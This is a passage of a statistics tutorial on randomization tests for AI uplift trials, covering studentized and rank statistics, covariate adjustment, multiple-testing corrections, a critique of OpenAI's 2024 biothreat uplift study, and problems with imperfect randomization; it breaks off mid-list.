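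Readers of an uplift trial may ask whether the model raised scores on average, which requires a test of the weak null hypothesis that the average effect is zero. Or they may ask whether the model helped anyone at all. A randomization test can address both questions, but a statistic that suits one may not suit the other.

### A trial with no average effect

Suppose 18 people write the vitamin C protocol, and all of them would score 2 without the model. With it, nine would score 4 and the other nine would score 0, misled by confident wrong advice. The average effect is zero, although the model would change everyone's score. The researchers give the model to six people chosen at random, and the other 12 work without it.

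The result depends only on how many of the nine potential gainers are among the six. There are 18,564 possible draws, so it is possible to work out exactly how often each result occurs and which two-sided p-value it gives:

| Gainers among the six | Probability | Difference in means | p-value, plain difference | p-value, studentized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5% | +2.00 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
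| 5 | 6.1% | +1.33 | 0.018 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 24.4% | +0.67 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 38.0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Results with two, one or no gainers mirror those with four, five and six.)

At a threshold of 0.05, the test based on the plain difference rejects whenever the six include at least five gainers or at most one, which happens 13.1% of the time. The sharp null is false here, so each rejection is correct. But a reader who takes a rejection as evidence of an average effect is wrong, because there is none.

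The test can also show a significant benefit when the model lowers scores on average. If only eight people would gain and ten would lose, the model would lower the average score by 0.22 points, but the trial would produce a significant result in the model's favor 3.2% of the time. A two-sided test should do so no more than 2.5% of the time even if the model had no effect. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, call this possibility "even more alarming" than an ordinary false positive.

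This happens because the redraws spread the scattered scores of 0 and 4 across both arms. In the trial, those scores are always in the model arm, where each counts for one-sixth of the average. In the redraws, two-thirds of them typically land in the larger arm, where each counts for only one-twelfth. The redrawn differences therefore vary too little, and the actual difference looks more unusual than it is.

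Formulas from Zhao and Ding (2020), in *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect*, show that a larger trial does not cure this. Let S₁² and S₀² be the variances of everyone's scores with and without the model, S_τ² the variance of the individual effects, and n₁ and n₀ the arm sizes, with N people in total. When the average effect is zero, the variance of the difference in means is approximately

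- S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_τ²/N over the trial's possible assignments
- S₁²/n₀ + S₀²/n₁ over the redraws

The redraws in effect divide each arm's variance by the size of the other arm. In the example, S₁² and S_τ² are about 4 and S₀² is zero. With one person in three receiving the model, the true variance is about 8/N, but the redraws give 6/N. The false positive rate for the average effect then settles at about 9%, and adding participants does not fix this.

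If 12 of the 18 people had received the model instead, the test would never have rejected. Wu and Ding show in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* that the plain difference is reliable for the weak null in large trials only if the arms are equal in size or their scores have the same variance. Rubric scores often have unequal variances because a floor or ceiling can compress one arm's scores more than the other's.

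### Studentizing the difference

The remedy is to divide the difference by a standard error that lets each arm have its own variance:

t = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the observed scores in each arm. The analyst has to recalculate the standard error in every redraw, along with the difference. Dividing everything by the standard error from the actual trial would leave the p-value unchanged. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of the theory, describes the studentized test as just as easy to run as the plain one.

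With five gainers among the six, t is 2.0 and the p-value rises from 0.018 to 0.061. The test now rejects only when all six people with the model gain or all six lose, which happens 0.9% of the time. (The standard error is zero in those two cases, and the analyst counts t as infinite.)

Studentizing works because it puts the trial and the redraws on the same scale. In a large trial, the redrawn values of t follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the variances in the two arms. If the average effect is zero, the trial's actual t follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of at most 1, so it is no more likely to be extreme than a redrawn t.

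The real t usually varies less than the redrawn ones because the standard error ignores the term −S_τ²/N. No trial can estimate this term reliably, because that would require each person's score under both conditions. The test is therefore conservative when effects vary. In a large version of the example, it would reject about 1.6% of the time.

Chung and Romano instead treat participants as random draws from two populations, so this term does not arise and the false positive rate approaches exactly 5%. Under their approach, the plain difference does worse in the 18-person example. If each person with the model had an independent 50% chance of gaining or losing, the plain test would reject 21.9% of the time and the studentized test 3.1%.

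The studentized test is exact for the sharp null, like any other randomization test. For the weak null it is only approximate, because it relies on both distributions being close to normal, and in small trials they may be far from it. Chung and Romano simulated one-sided tests of medians on two normal distributions with the same center but different spreads. Studentizing reduced the false positive rate only from 15.2% to 14.6% with groups of 13 and 21, but from 23.1% to 6.2% with 101 in each group. Medians are a harder case than means, and a plain comparison of medians can fail even when the arms are equal in size. Still, a team with 15 people per arm shouldn't describe its p-value as exact for the average effect.

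### Why equal arms make studentizing redundant

If two arms have n people each, the plain and studentized differences give the same p-value. Let d be the difference in means and SST the sum of squared deviations of all the scores from their overall average. The squared standard error is then

(s₁² + s₀²)/n = (SST − nd²/2) / (n(n − 1))

Shuffling the labels does not change the scores, so SST is the same in every redraw. The standard error therefore depends only on d, and it shrinks as d moves away from zero in either direction. So t ranks the allocations in the same order as d, and the 12-person example from the previous section gives a p-value of 0.065 with either statistic.

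With arms of 6 and 12, studentizing can change how the redraws rank. The earlier trial with five gainers among the six has a difference of 1.33 points and a t of 2.0. In 330 of the redraws, the difference is also 1.33 points, but t is 2.7 because the one score of 0 has moved to the larger arm. In another 792 redraws, the model arm is 1.17 points behind and t is −2.6, so the plain test counts them as less extreme than the actual result and the studentized test counts them as more extreme. These 792 redraws account for almost all of the rise in the p-value.

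Teams should use arms of equal size when they can, because this protects a comparison of two means in large trials without any change to the test. The protection doesn't extend to trials with three or more arms analyzed together. When the analysis includes a pre-test, the standard error depends on more than the difference, so studentizing can change the p-value even with equal arms.

A stratified trial still needs the right redraws when the statistic is studentized. Bugni and colleagues found that, with an even split in each stratum, shuffling freely across strata gives a test of the average effect that is too conservative, even with a studentized statistic. Shuffling only within strata brings the false positive rate to the intended level in large samples.

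### Rank tests and heavy ties

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test replaces the scores with their ranks and adds up the ranks in the model arm. Participants with the same score each get the average of the ranks they occupy. With fixed arm sizes, the rank sum always increases with the estimated probability of superiority, so both give the same p-value.

The Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic is attractive for a rubric with unevenly spaced levels, but it has the same limitation as the plain difference in means. Its randomization test is exact for the sharp null, but it can reject too often when the probability of superiority is 0.5 and the arms have different spreads.

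The Brunner-Munzel test is a studentized alternative. It gives each participant a placement, which is the share of the other arm that they outscore, counting ties as half. The average placement in the model arm is the estimated probability of superiority, p̂. If v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the placements in the two arms, the statistic is

(p̂ − 0.5) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀)

The permutation version compares this statistic with the values it takes when the labels are shuffled. Chung and Romano credit Neubert and Brunner with a studentized Wilcoxon test of this kind that allows ties.

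The 18-person trial is a severe test of these methods. Two-thirds of the participants always score exactly 2, and the true probability of superiority is 0.5. The table gives exact rejection rates for that trial and for a version with 12 people, six of whom would gain two points and six of whom would lose two:

| Statistic | 6 with the model, 12 without | 6 with the model, 6 without |
|---|---|---|
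| Difference in means | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Studentized difference | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Wilcoxon | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Permuted Brunner-Munzel | 0.9% | 0.2% |

(Two-sided tests with a threshold of 0.05.)

Making the arms equal in size fixes the problem for the difference in means but not for the Wilcoxon test. Suppose five of the six people with the model gain. In the trial with equal arms, 164 of the 924 allocations give a difference in means at least as extreme as the one observed (p = 0.177), but only 14 give a rank sum as extreme (p = 0.015). The five scores of 4 have an average rank of 10, the six scores of 2 have an average rank of 4.5, and the single 0 has a rank of 1. Ranking therefore exaggerates the gains by making the step from 2 to 4 larger than the step from 0 to 2.

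Studentizing corrects this, but the rates of 0.2% and 0.9% show how conservative a test can become with so few distinct results. A less extreme pattern of gains and losses would produce less extreme rates. The case is still a reason to prefer Brunner-Munzel when the claim is about the probability of superiority, and to present a permuted Wilcoxon p-value only as evidence against the sharp null.

A rank test can also give a different result from the primary analysis because it measures something else. Zhao and Ding point out that rank statistics generally target quantities other than the average effect. If the primary result is a difference in average points, a randomization test of that same difference is a closer check than a rank test. If the primary analysis is a proportional-odds regression, which without covariates is nearly equivalent to a Wilcoxon test, a rank statistic is the better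 match.

### Two ways to use a pre-test

A pre-test can make a randomization test more sensitive, just as it does for ANCOVA. Zhao and Ding compare two ways to include one.

The first way is to regress everyone's final scores on their pre-test scores, ignoring the arms, and then run an ordinary randomization test on the residuals, the part of each score that the pre-test doesn't explain. The analyst needs to fit the regression only once, because if the sharp null is true, the residuals are the same under every assignment.

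The second way is to fit the full regression, including the arm, in every redraw and use the estimated effect or its t-value as the statistic.

Both methods are exact for the sharp null even if the regression describes the data poorly. Fitting a separate pre-test regression in each arm and then shuffling the residuals does not guarantee exactness, because those residuals depend on who was in which arm and would have been different under another assignment.

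Zhao and Ding examined four estimates of the effect, each used alone, divided by its ordinary standard error, or divided by its robust standard error, which gave 12 statistics. The four estimates were the unadjusted difference, the difference in residuals, the ANCOVA estimate, and the estimate from Lin's regression, which gives each arm its own slope. In large samples, all 12 statistics were reliable for the weak null when the arms were the same size, but only the four robust t-statistics were reliable when the sizes differed.

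Among those four, Zhao and Ding recommend the robust t from Lin's regression. In large samples it has the smallest standard error, so it should detect real effects most often. The residual and ANCOVA versions, which use one slope for both arms, can do worse than making no adjustment.

Their simulation showed both problems. It had 500 participants in three strata, with 20% of each stratum treated and effects that varied with the covariate. When the average effect was zero, the eight statistics without robust standard errors rejected the null too often. When the average effect was about 0.1, Lin's version had the most power, and the residual and ANCOVA versions had less power than the unadjusted t.

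Zhao and Ding also reanalyzed an experiment on 219 students at a rural school in Peru, some of whom watched a video of a doctor recommending iron pills. They used the robust t from Lin's regression to compare these students' average grades with those of students who watched a control video. The p-value was 0.015 using the bell curve and 0.017 using the randomization test. In one class, with 15 students in one arm and 16 in the other, the values were 0.001 and 0.003. Most of the randomization p-values were slightly larger than the bell-curve ones, and Zhao and Ding argue that the randomization p-values are more trustworthy in groups this small because they are exact for the sharp null.

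For an uplift trial, the main advantage is that the randomization test can reuse the robust t-value from the planned regression. The analyst compares it with the t-values from redrawn allocations instead of with a t distribution. The estimate, covariates and standard error stay the same, so any gap between the two p-values comes from the reference distribution, apart from simulation error. A residual-based test would also change the statistic, which would make a gap harder to explain.

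This favors using the regression the team chose for its primary analysis. In a small trial with equal arms, that will usually be ordinary ANCOVA, whose robust t is also reliable for the weak null in large samples. In a very small trial, Lin's regression can fail on some redraws because everyone in one arm may have the same pre-test score, which leaves no slope to estimate. With clearly unequal arms and enough people, Lin's regression is the better choice for both the primary analysis and the randomization test.

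Adjustment is necessary if the researchers redrew the allocation until the arms looked balanced, a method called rerandomization. Zhao and Ding found that when the test's redraws follow the same balance rule, even the unadjusted robust t can fail for the weak null, while the three adjusted versions remain reliable.

### Redrawing only similar allocations

Another way to handle an unlucky draw is to change the reference set. *A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments* (Hennessy, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) compares the actual result only with results under allocations that have the same imbalance.

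They give the example of 50 men and 50 women, half of whom receive a treatment that does nothing. Men tend to have higher outcomes, and by chance 35 of the 50 treated people are men. An ordinary randomization test rejects the null hypothesis 5% of the time across all possible assignments, but about 20% of the time across assignments with 35 treated men. The conditional test shuffles the labels separately among men and among women, so every reshuffle also has 35 treated men, and the rejection rate for these assignments returns to 5%.

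The test also keeps its overall false positive rate. If the rate is at most 5% within each group of similar allocations, it is at most 5% across all of them. The analyst has to define the groups before seeing the outcomes.

Hennessy and colleagues applied the test to an ordinal outcome, product ratings from 1 to 3. A company had mailed each participant one of 11 versions of the product, and 2,256 participants rated theirs. The team grouped participants into seven clusters using eight characteristics, such as age and income, and shuffled the product labels within clusters. The p-value for the difference between the two best versions fell from 0.06 to 0.04.

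This is weak evidence that conditioning helped. Each p-value came from 1,000 shuffles, so simulation error alone could account for much of the change. The comparison was also one of 55, with no correction for multiple tests. Hennessy and colleagues call the improvement marginal and suggest that the characteristics may not have predicted the ratings very well. The company also collected those characteristics in the same survey as the ratings, after people had used the product, too late for them to serve as a proper baseline.

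Conditioning and regression adjustment often give similar results, but they are not interchangeable. In simulations by Hennessy and colleagues, both kept their power as the covariate became more predictive, while the unadjusted test lost power. Only the conditional test kept a 5% false positive rate when the imbalance was extreme, with 40 of the 50 people in one stratum receiving the treatment. An erratum withdrew a claim that the plain and stratum-weighted differences always give the same p-value in a conditional test. In a counterexample with five people, the p-values were 1 and 2/3.

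Branson and Miratrix (2019), in *Randomization Tests that Condition on Non-Categorical Covariate Balance*, extended the idea to covariates such as a continuous pre-test score. Redrawn assignments would too rarely match the actual balance exactly, so their method accepts those whose overall imbalance falls within a chosen range of the actual imbalance. It performed about as well as a randomization test with a regression-based statistic.

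They also warn that conditioning can leave too few allocations for a p-value below 0.05. If six people fall into two strata of three, and one person in each has the model, only nine allocations remain. Reusing the regression is therefore more practical for most small trials, though conditioning is an option if the draw put most of the experienced people in one arm.

### Testing whether the model helped anyone

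Some uplift questions don't concern the average. A developer worried about misuse may want to know whether access to the model helped any participant do better, even if it confused others. The relevant null hypothesis is that nobody gained:

Y(1) − Y(0) ≤ 0 for every participant

This is a bounded null hypothesis, which allows the model to lower scores by any amount, and by different amounts for different people. The sharp null is the special case in which every effect is zero.

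Caughey and colleagues, in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, proved that many one-sided randomization tests designed for the sharp null are also valid for the bounded null. For example, suppose the test statistic is the difference in means and the model only lowers scores. All the lowered scores are in the model arm, so they reduce the actual difference by the full amount. In a redraw, some of them move to the other arm, where they increase the difference. The harm therefore reduces the actual difference by at least as much as it reduces any redrawn one, so it cannot make the p-value smaller.

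The one-sided p-value in the 12-person example was 0.032, which at a threshold of 0.05 is evidence that at least one of the 12 would score higher with the model than without it. Since scores are whole numbers, that person's gain must be at least one point. The test doesn't assume that everyone gained equally, and the result is exact even with six people per arm.

This also gives a better reading of the 18-person trial. When the plain difference was significant in the model's favor, the model had helped someone even though it hadn't raised the average. Nine of the 18 people would have gained, but the result doesn't identify them or rule out equal or greater harm to others.

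Caughey and colleagues also show how to estimate how many people an intervention affected. They reanalyzed data on benzene exposure and chromosome damage, matching 20 exposed people with 20 unexposed ones and treating exposure within the matched group as random. They concluded with 90% confidence that exposure would harm at least 15 of the 40. An uplift trial could support a similar statement about how many participants the model would help, without having to assume that assignment was random.

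The result covers the difference in means and the Wilcoxon rank sum with averaged ranks for ties. It also covers Stephenson rank statistics, which count the groups of a chosen size in which the top scorer had the treatment. With groups of two, this is almost the same as Wilcoxon. Larger groups give more weight to the highest scores, which helps detect a treatment that greatly benefits a few people. This could suit a misuse trial where a few unusually good protocols matter more than a small general improvement. But a low ceiling on the rubric would limit the advantage, because the best performers would all get the same score.

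Studentized statistics don't generally have the properties the proof requires. Suppose that all six people with the model score 2, while five of the six without it score 1 and the other scores 2. The studentized difference is 5.0. If one person with the model had scored 4 instead, the model arm would have done better, but the studentized difference would fall to 3.1 because the scores would be more spread out.

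The plain and studentized differences give the same p-value when the two arms are equal in size, labels are shuffled freely between them, and there are no covariates. A single one-sided test can then serve as an approximate test of the average effect and an exact test of the claim that nobody was helped. With unequal arms or a regression-based statistic, the team should plan a separate one-sided test of the claim that nobody was helped, using the plain difference.

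## Testing several rubric items, tasks or arms at once

The examples so far gave each participant one score and compared two arms, but many trials have far more scores or more arms. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with five metrics, five tasks, and separate groups of experts and students, so testing every combination takes 50 tests. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) divided participants into three groups, covered four domains and used nine metrics, five of which apply separately to each stage of a plan. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

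### How false positives add up

If the AI model has no effect, one test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive among ten independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With 50 independent tests it is 92%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests or, equivalently, multiplies every p-value by that number. Ten tests at a threshold of 0.005 have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, however the tests are related.

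Bonferroni is too strict when the items are correlated, and rubric items usually are, because a participant who does well on one part tends to do well on the others. In the extreme case, where ten items always receive the same marks, the ten tests are equivalent to one test, with a false positive rate of 5% without correction and 0.5% with Bonferroni. In a less extreme case simulated in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), Bonferroni kept the rate below 2% when the target was 5%.

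A trial can also be too small for any result to be significant after correcting for multiple tests. With six people per arm, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0022, which becomes 0.11 when multiplied by 50.

Clinical trials usually avoid the multiple testing problem by naming one primary outcome. *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance* recommends defining a hierarchy of outcomes before the trial and basing the conclusion on the primary one. Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming (2023), in *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, describe two other cases in which the FDA asks for no correction: when a company must show an effect on every primary outcome, and when it tests the second outcome only if the first is significant. An uplift team that wants to know which of several items improved does need a correction, but it can use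 one that accounts for the correlation between items.

### The Westfall-Young procedure

This method, named after the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young, tests all the items together:

1. Calculate a statistic for every item from the actual allocation, such as the difference between the arms divided by its standard error.
2. Redraw the allocation once, using the trial's assignment rule. Each participant takes all of their item scores to their new arm.
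3. Recalculate every item's statistic and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For each item, find how often the recorded maximum is at least as large as the item's actual statistic. This is the item's adjusted p-value.

The correction adapts to how closely the items are related because each person's scores stay together. If the items are near-duplicates, the largest of ten statistics is barely larger than any one of them, so the correction is slight. If they are unrelated, the largest tends to be clearly larger than the others, and the correction is about as strict as Bonferroni. The test remains exact because permutation tests work just as well when each person's outcome is a list of numbers, as *Randomization Inference* notes.

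A real effect on one item does not cause false positives on the others. Suppose the model improves calibration but changes nobody's score for quantities. The calibration scores can raise the recorded maxima, which only makes it harder to reject the null for quantities. The family-wise error rate therefore stays at or below 5% whichever items the model affects.

The statistics have to be on a common scale, or an item scored from 0 to 10 will dominate one scored from 0 to 2. One solution is to divide each statistic by its standard error. The version described in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) instead turns each statistic into a p-value and records the smallest, which takes more computation.

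### A three-item example

Suppose that 20 people write the vitamin C protocol, ten in each arm, and graders mark three parts of it as right or wrong:

| Parts right | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 2 |
| Method and quantities | 1 | 0 |
| Method and calibration | 1 | 0 |
| Quantities and calibration | 0 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 7 |

Ten of the 20 people got each part right, so all three items have the same spread and the analyst can compare the raw differences. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten people who get the model. Going through all of them gives these two-sided p-values:

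| Item | Right with the model | Right without | Unadjusted p | Bonferroni | Westfall-Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 8 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.048 |
| Quantities | 7 | 3 | 0.179 | 0.537 | 0.306 |
| Calibration | 7 | 3 | 0.179 | 0.537 | 0.306 |

For method, the difference is six people. For each item, 4,252 allocations produce a difference that large. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by three, giving 12,756, but it counts some allocations more than once because many produce the difference for two or three items. Only 8,860 allocations produce it for at least one item. The correlation between any two items here is 0.8, and the result for method is significant at 0.05 if each allocation is counted once, but not with Bonferroni.

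A step-down version is slightly less strict. Once the analyst has rejected the null for the method item, the maximum needs to cover only the two remaining items, and their adjusted p-values fall from 0.306 to 0.255. Holm's method is the step-down version of Bonferroni. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the last by one, but it ignores the correlation between items. In simulations by Watson and colleagues with two outcomes, one of which had a real effect, Bonferroni's false positive rate was about 2.5%, while Holm's method and a step-down method similar to Westfall-Young were close to 5%.

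The smallest-p version also has an advantage when nearly everyone scores at the floor on an item. Suppose the rubric had a fourth item that only three of the 20 people got right. Even if all three had the model, the item's p-value would be 0.21. Bonferroni would still multiply every p-value by four instead of three. The smallest-p version would leave the 0.048 for method unchanged, because the fourth item can never have a p-value that low.

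### Moving a person or team as a whole

The 60 marks came from 20 people, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. The model arm got 22 of its 30 marks right and the other arm got eight. Shuffling the 60 marks individually gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0007 for this difference. Reassigning the 20 people to arms, keeping each person's marks together, gives 0.048, about 70 times as large.

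Only the second figure is valid, because the trial assigned people, not individual marks, to arms. When a strong participant is assigned to the model arm, all three of their marks go there. Shuffling marks individually separates them, so the shuffled totals vary much less than they would if the researchers repeated the actual assignment. With these scores, the shuffle gives p < 0.05 whenever the model arm gets at least 20 or at most 10 marks right. Random assignment of people would produce such a total 15% of the time even if the model had no effect.

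The same happens when each participant completes several tasks. If each person has m scores with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an arm's average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if the scores were independent. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1.8 times as large, and in a large trial shuffling single scores gives a false positive rate of 14% at a threshold of 0.05. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 26%. More tasks per person make each person's average more reliable, but they don't add any randomized units.

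Some trials randomize within each person, for instance by randomly choosing which tasks they do with the model. The analyst should then redraw the assignments separately for each person. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, one group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Because that order was not randomized, a randomization test cannot separate the model's effect from the benefit of a second day's work.

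If people work in teams, the test should reassign whole teams. Walsh (2024) describes a RAND study in which 15 groups of three planned together, some of them with a chatbot. There are 6,435 ways to give a model to eight of 15 teams, whereas shuffling the 45 people would allow nearly four trillion allocations, almost all of them impossible in the trial because they would split teams. Partway through, RAND added a group with a lot of experience of language models, and its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. A group recruited for its skills should stay out of the reassignment unless the researchers also assigned it to an arm at random.

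Watson and colleagues simulated trials with seven groups of people per arm, two outcomes and no treatment effect. Standard regression software gave at least one false positive in 16% of trials. Randomization tests that reassigned whole groups between arms lowered this to about 10%, the rate expected from two uncorrected tests, and correcting for the two outcomes lowered it to about 5%.

### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study

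The best-known argument about multiple testing in uplift research concerns a trial OpenAI published in January 2024. It had 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, 25 people could use GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 only the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students.

OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for every metric, task and group, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found no significant differences. Rank tests gave the same result. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive. But it noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, without specifying whether this applied to experts, students or both.

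The report doesn't give the number of tests either. If there were 50, the threshold for each was 0.001. With 25 people per arm, an effect must be about 1.2 standard deviations for a t-test at that threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 0.7 for a single test at 0.05.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction needless. He argued that Bonferroni is for "fishing expeditions" with many unrelated tests and no prior hypothesis, but that this study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He wanted a single t-test on pooled accuracy, or an ANCOVA. He also pointed out that a non-significant result from such small groups does not show there was no effect.

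One reader replied that a study reporting dozens of outcomes obviously has to correct for them, and that failing to do so helped cause psychology's replication crisis. Walsh reported that the results would have been significant without the correction, which goes further than OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, still gives the corrected result, listing the study as having found "no statistically significant uplift".

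Marcus was right that a single test of total accuracy needs no correction, provided the researchers chose it in advance. But OpenAI's report doesn't name a primary outcome among its five metrics, and a reader who picks total accuracy after seeing the results might have chosen a different test if the results had been different.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent like coin flips. If their scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of the GPT-4 group leading on all five would be roughly 1 in 6. He also highlighted a task where four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. Random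 assignment alone would put at least four of those five people in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time.

A joint randomization test could show whether the Bonferroni correction hid a significant result. In each redraw, the analyst would randomly assign 25 of the 50 experts and 25 of the 50 students to the treatment arm, keep each person's scores on all metrics and tasks together, and record the largest of the 50 test statistics. OpenAI offered its raw data for download, so outsiders could run this test if the files link each score to a participant. A separate randomization test of total accuracy would show whether the result in the footnote depends on the t-test's assumptions.

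Neither test can show which outcome should have been primary, or whether a difference of 0.88 points matters in practice. They also can't show why experts appeared to gain more than students, because the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI argued that missing a real risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm. Westfall-Young recovers some of the power that Bonferroni loses, but a team that shares this concern should also choose its threshold with it in mind before the trial and recruit more people.

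### Three or more arms

A trial can also compare several models. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one in which OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. With three arms, analysts usually start with an overall test of whether the arm made any difference. The sharp null is that each person would get the same score in all three arms, so the analyst redraws everyone's assignment from all three.

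The statistic has to measure how far apart the arm averages are. One that also suits the weak null is the studentized statistic from *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, which for a comparison of averages is

X² = Σ wⱼ(Ȳⱼ − Ȳ*)², with wⱼ = nⱼ/sⱼ²

where nⱼ, Ȳⱼ and sⱼ² are the size, average and variance of arm j, and Ȳ* is the average of the arm averages, weighted by wⱼ. Arms with noisy scores count for less.

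A small p-value from this test doesn't show which arms differ. To compare GPT-4o with the internet, the analyst redraws assignments only among the people in those two arms and leaves the research-version arm unchanged. The null hypothesis is that each person would get the same score with GPT-4o as with the internet. This doesn't determine what people who used the research version would have scored with either, so the analyst cannot reassign them. The restricted test is valid for the same reason as the conditional tests of Hennessy and colleagues, except that it holds the membership of the third arm fixed instead of the imbalance.

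Redrawing all three arms to compare two of them can make the test either too lenient or too strict. Suppose the arms are large and equal in size, and the two being compared have the same average and spread. If everyone in the third arm gets that average score, the pooled variance is a third too small, and the false positive rate is 11% instead of 5%. If the third arm instead has the usual spread but is three standard deviations ahead, the pooled variance is three times too large, and the difference between the other two arms has to be 1.7 times as big to reach significance.

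When the trial fixed its arm sizes, the restricted redraw is a simple shuffle between two arms, within any strata. It is harder with minimization or a biased coin, because rerunning the program and keeping only the draws that give the third arm the people actually assigned to it would take far too long. With ten people in each of three arms, a simple draw would match only once in 30 million tries. Wang, Rosenberger and Uschner (2019), in *Randomization tests for multiarmed randomized clinical trials*, developed a faster algorithm for such comparisons.

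With three arms, the three pairwise comparisons need no further correction if the analyst makes them only after the overall test is significant at 0.05. If all three arms are equivalent, the overall test limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. If just two are equivalent, only one comparison can produce a false positive. With four arms, two separate pairs may be equivalent, so the analyst has to test more combinations first, a method called closed testing. Oden, Vanveldhuisen and colleagues simulated a clinical trial in *SCORE Study Report 8* and found that closed testing of pairs had more power than Hochberg's method, another way of adjusting p-values.

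If the researchers care only about how each model compares with the internet, they can again use the maximum of the test statistics. The comparisons are correlated because they share a control arm, so if that arm happens to get weak participants, every model looks better. *On Steel's Test with Ties* (Scholz, 2023) derives the randomization distribution for a rank test of this kind when many scores are tied, as they usually are on a rubric.

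## When randomization was imperfect or participants dropped out

A randomization test is valid only if the analyst knows the assignment rule, so that the allocation can be redrawn, and each participant has a score that would have been the same in either arm if the AI model had no effect. Some problems with randomization or dropout violate one of these conditions, while others leave the test valid but change what its result means.

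| Problem | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Staff balance or swap people by a rule that nobody recorded | The analyst can't redraw the allocation and has to try every plausible rule |
| The arms run at different times | At best, the test can't separate the model from the date |
| Participants drop out | Scores are missing, and a test on the remaining people can be invalid |
| The control arm uses AI in secret | Valid, but with less power |
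| The model changes during the trial | Valid, but for a changing product |
| Participants help each other | Valid only for a broader null hypothesis |

### Balancing by hand

Researchers running small trials are tempted to interfere with random assignment when the arms look uneven. Heckman, Moon and colleagues write in *Analyzing social experiments as implemented* that initial randomization plans are "almost always compromised" in practice. In *Using a Satisficing Model of Experimenter Decision-Making to Guide Finite-Sample Inference*, Karapakula and Heckman (2020) cite a survey of 25 leading researchers who run randomized experiments. When responses were weighted by the number of experiments each researcher had run, 52% had at some point decided subjectively whether to redraw an assignment, and 15% had used a statistical rule.

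A rule for redrawing the assignment does no harm if the analyst can program it. *A protocol for a three-arm cluster randomized controlled superiority trial*, which concerns teaching methods in Swedish preschools, describes two such rules. The researchers redrew the assignment if units of the same preschool got different interventions, or if the children's ages showed "obvious skewings" between arms. An analyst could program the first rule but not the second, because nobody defined "obvious".

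The 12 people from the earlier worked example show how much this can matter. Six were novices and six were experienced, and the model arm had three of each. Suppose the coordinator remembers only that they kept drawing names until the arms "looked balanced" on experience. Here are three rules that fit this description more or less loosely:

| Experienced people allowed in each arm | Possible allocations | Two-sided p-value |
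|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | 400 | 0.015 |
| Two to four | 850 | 0.047 |
| Any number | 924 | 0.065 |

The scores are the same in every row. If the team can't exclude any of the three rules, the safe p-value is the largest, 0.065, because one of the three is the real rule and its p-value can't be higher than that.

If participants switched arms after the draw, the problem is easier to handle when the team saved the original list of assignments. The analyst then counts everyone in the arm they were first assigned to, even if a coordinator moved them later, and redraws the assignments by the original rule. The test stays valid, though the switches reduce its power somewhat.

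Running the arms at different times can be worse. If a team gives the model to everyone who signs up in March and recruits the control arm in May, assignment wasn't random and there is no allocation to redraw. If the team randomizes people first and then schedules the arms in different months, the test is valid, but only for the hypothesis that the combination of model and month changed nobody's score. A rejection could come from a new coordinator or a heat wave. Some of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest staggered scheduling to keep the arms from mixing, but it creates this problem. Running many short sessions for each arm in random order would keep the arms apart without tying either to one period, although the analyst must then redraw the assignment of whole sessions, not individual participants.

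### The Perry Preschool Project

The best-known attempts to recover a lost assignment rule concern the Perry Preschool Project in Ypsilanti, Michigan. Between 1962 and 1965, it enrolled 123 disadvantaged African American children from 104 families, in five cohorts. Most children in the preschool program attended for two years, two and a half hours each weekday, and got a weekly home visit from a teacher. The reported long-term benefits became central to the case for early childhood programs in the United States.

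Heckman, Pinto and Shaikh (2024), in *Dealing with imperfect randomization*, describe how the staff formed the arms in each cohort:

1. They put younger siblings of earlier participants in the same arm as the older sibling.
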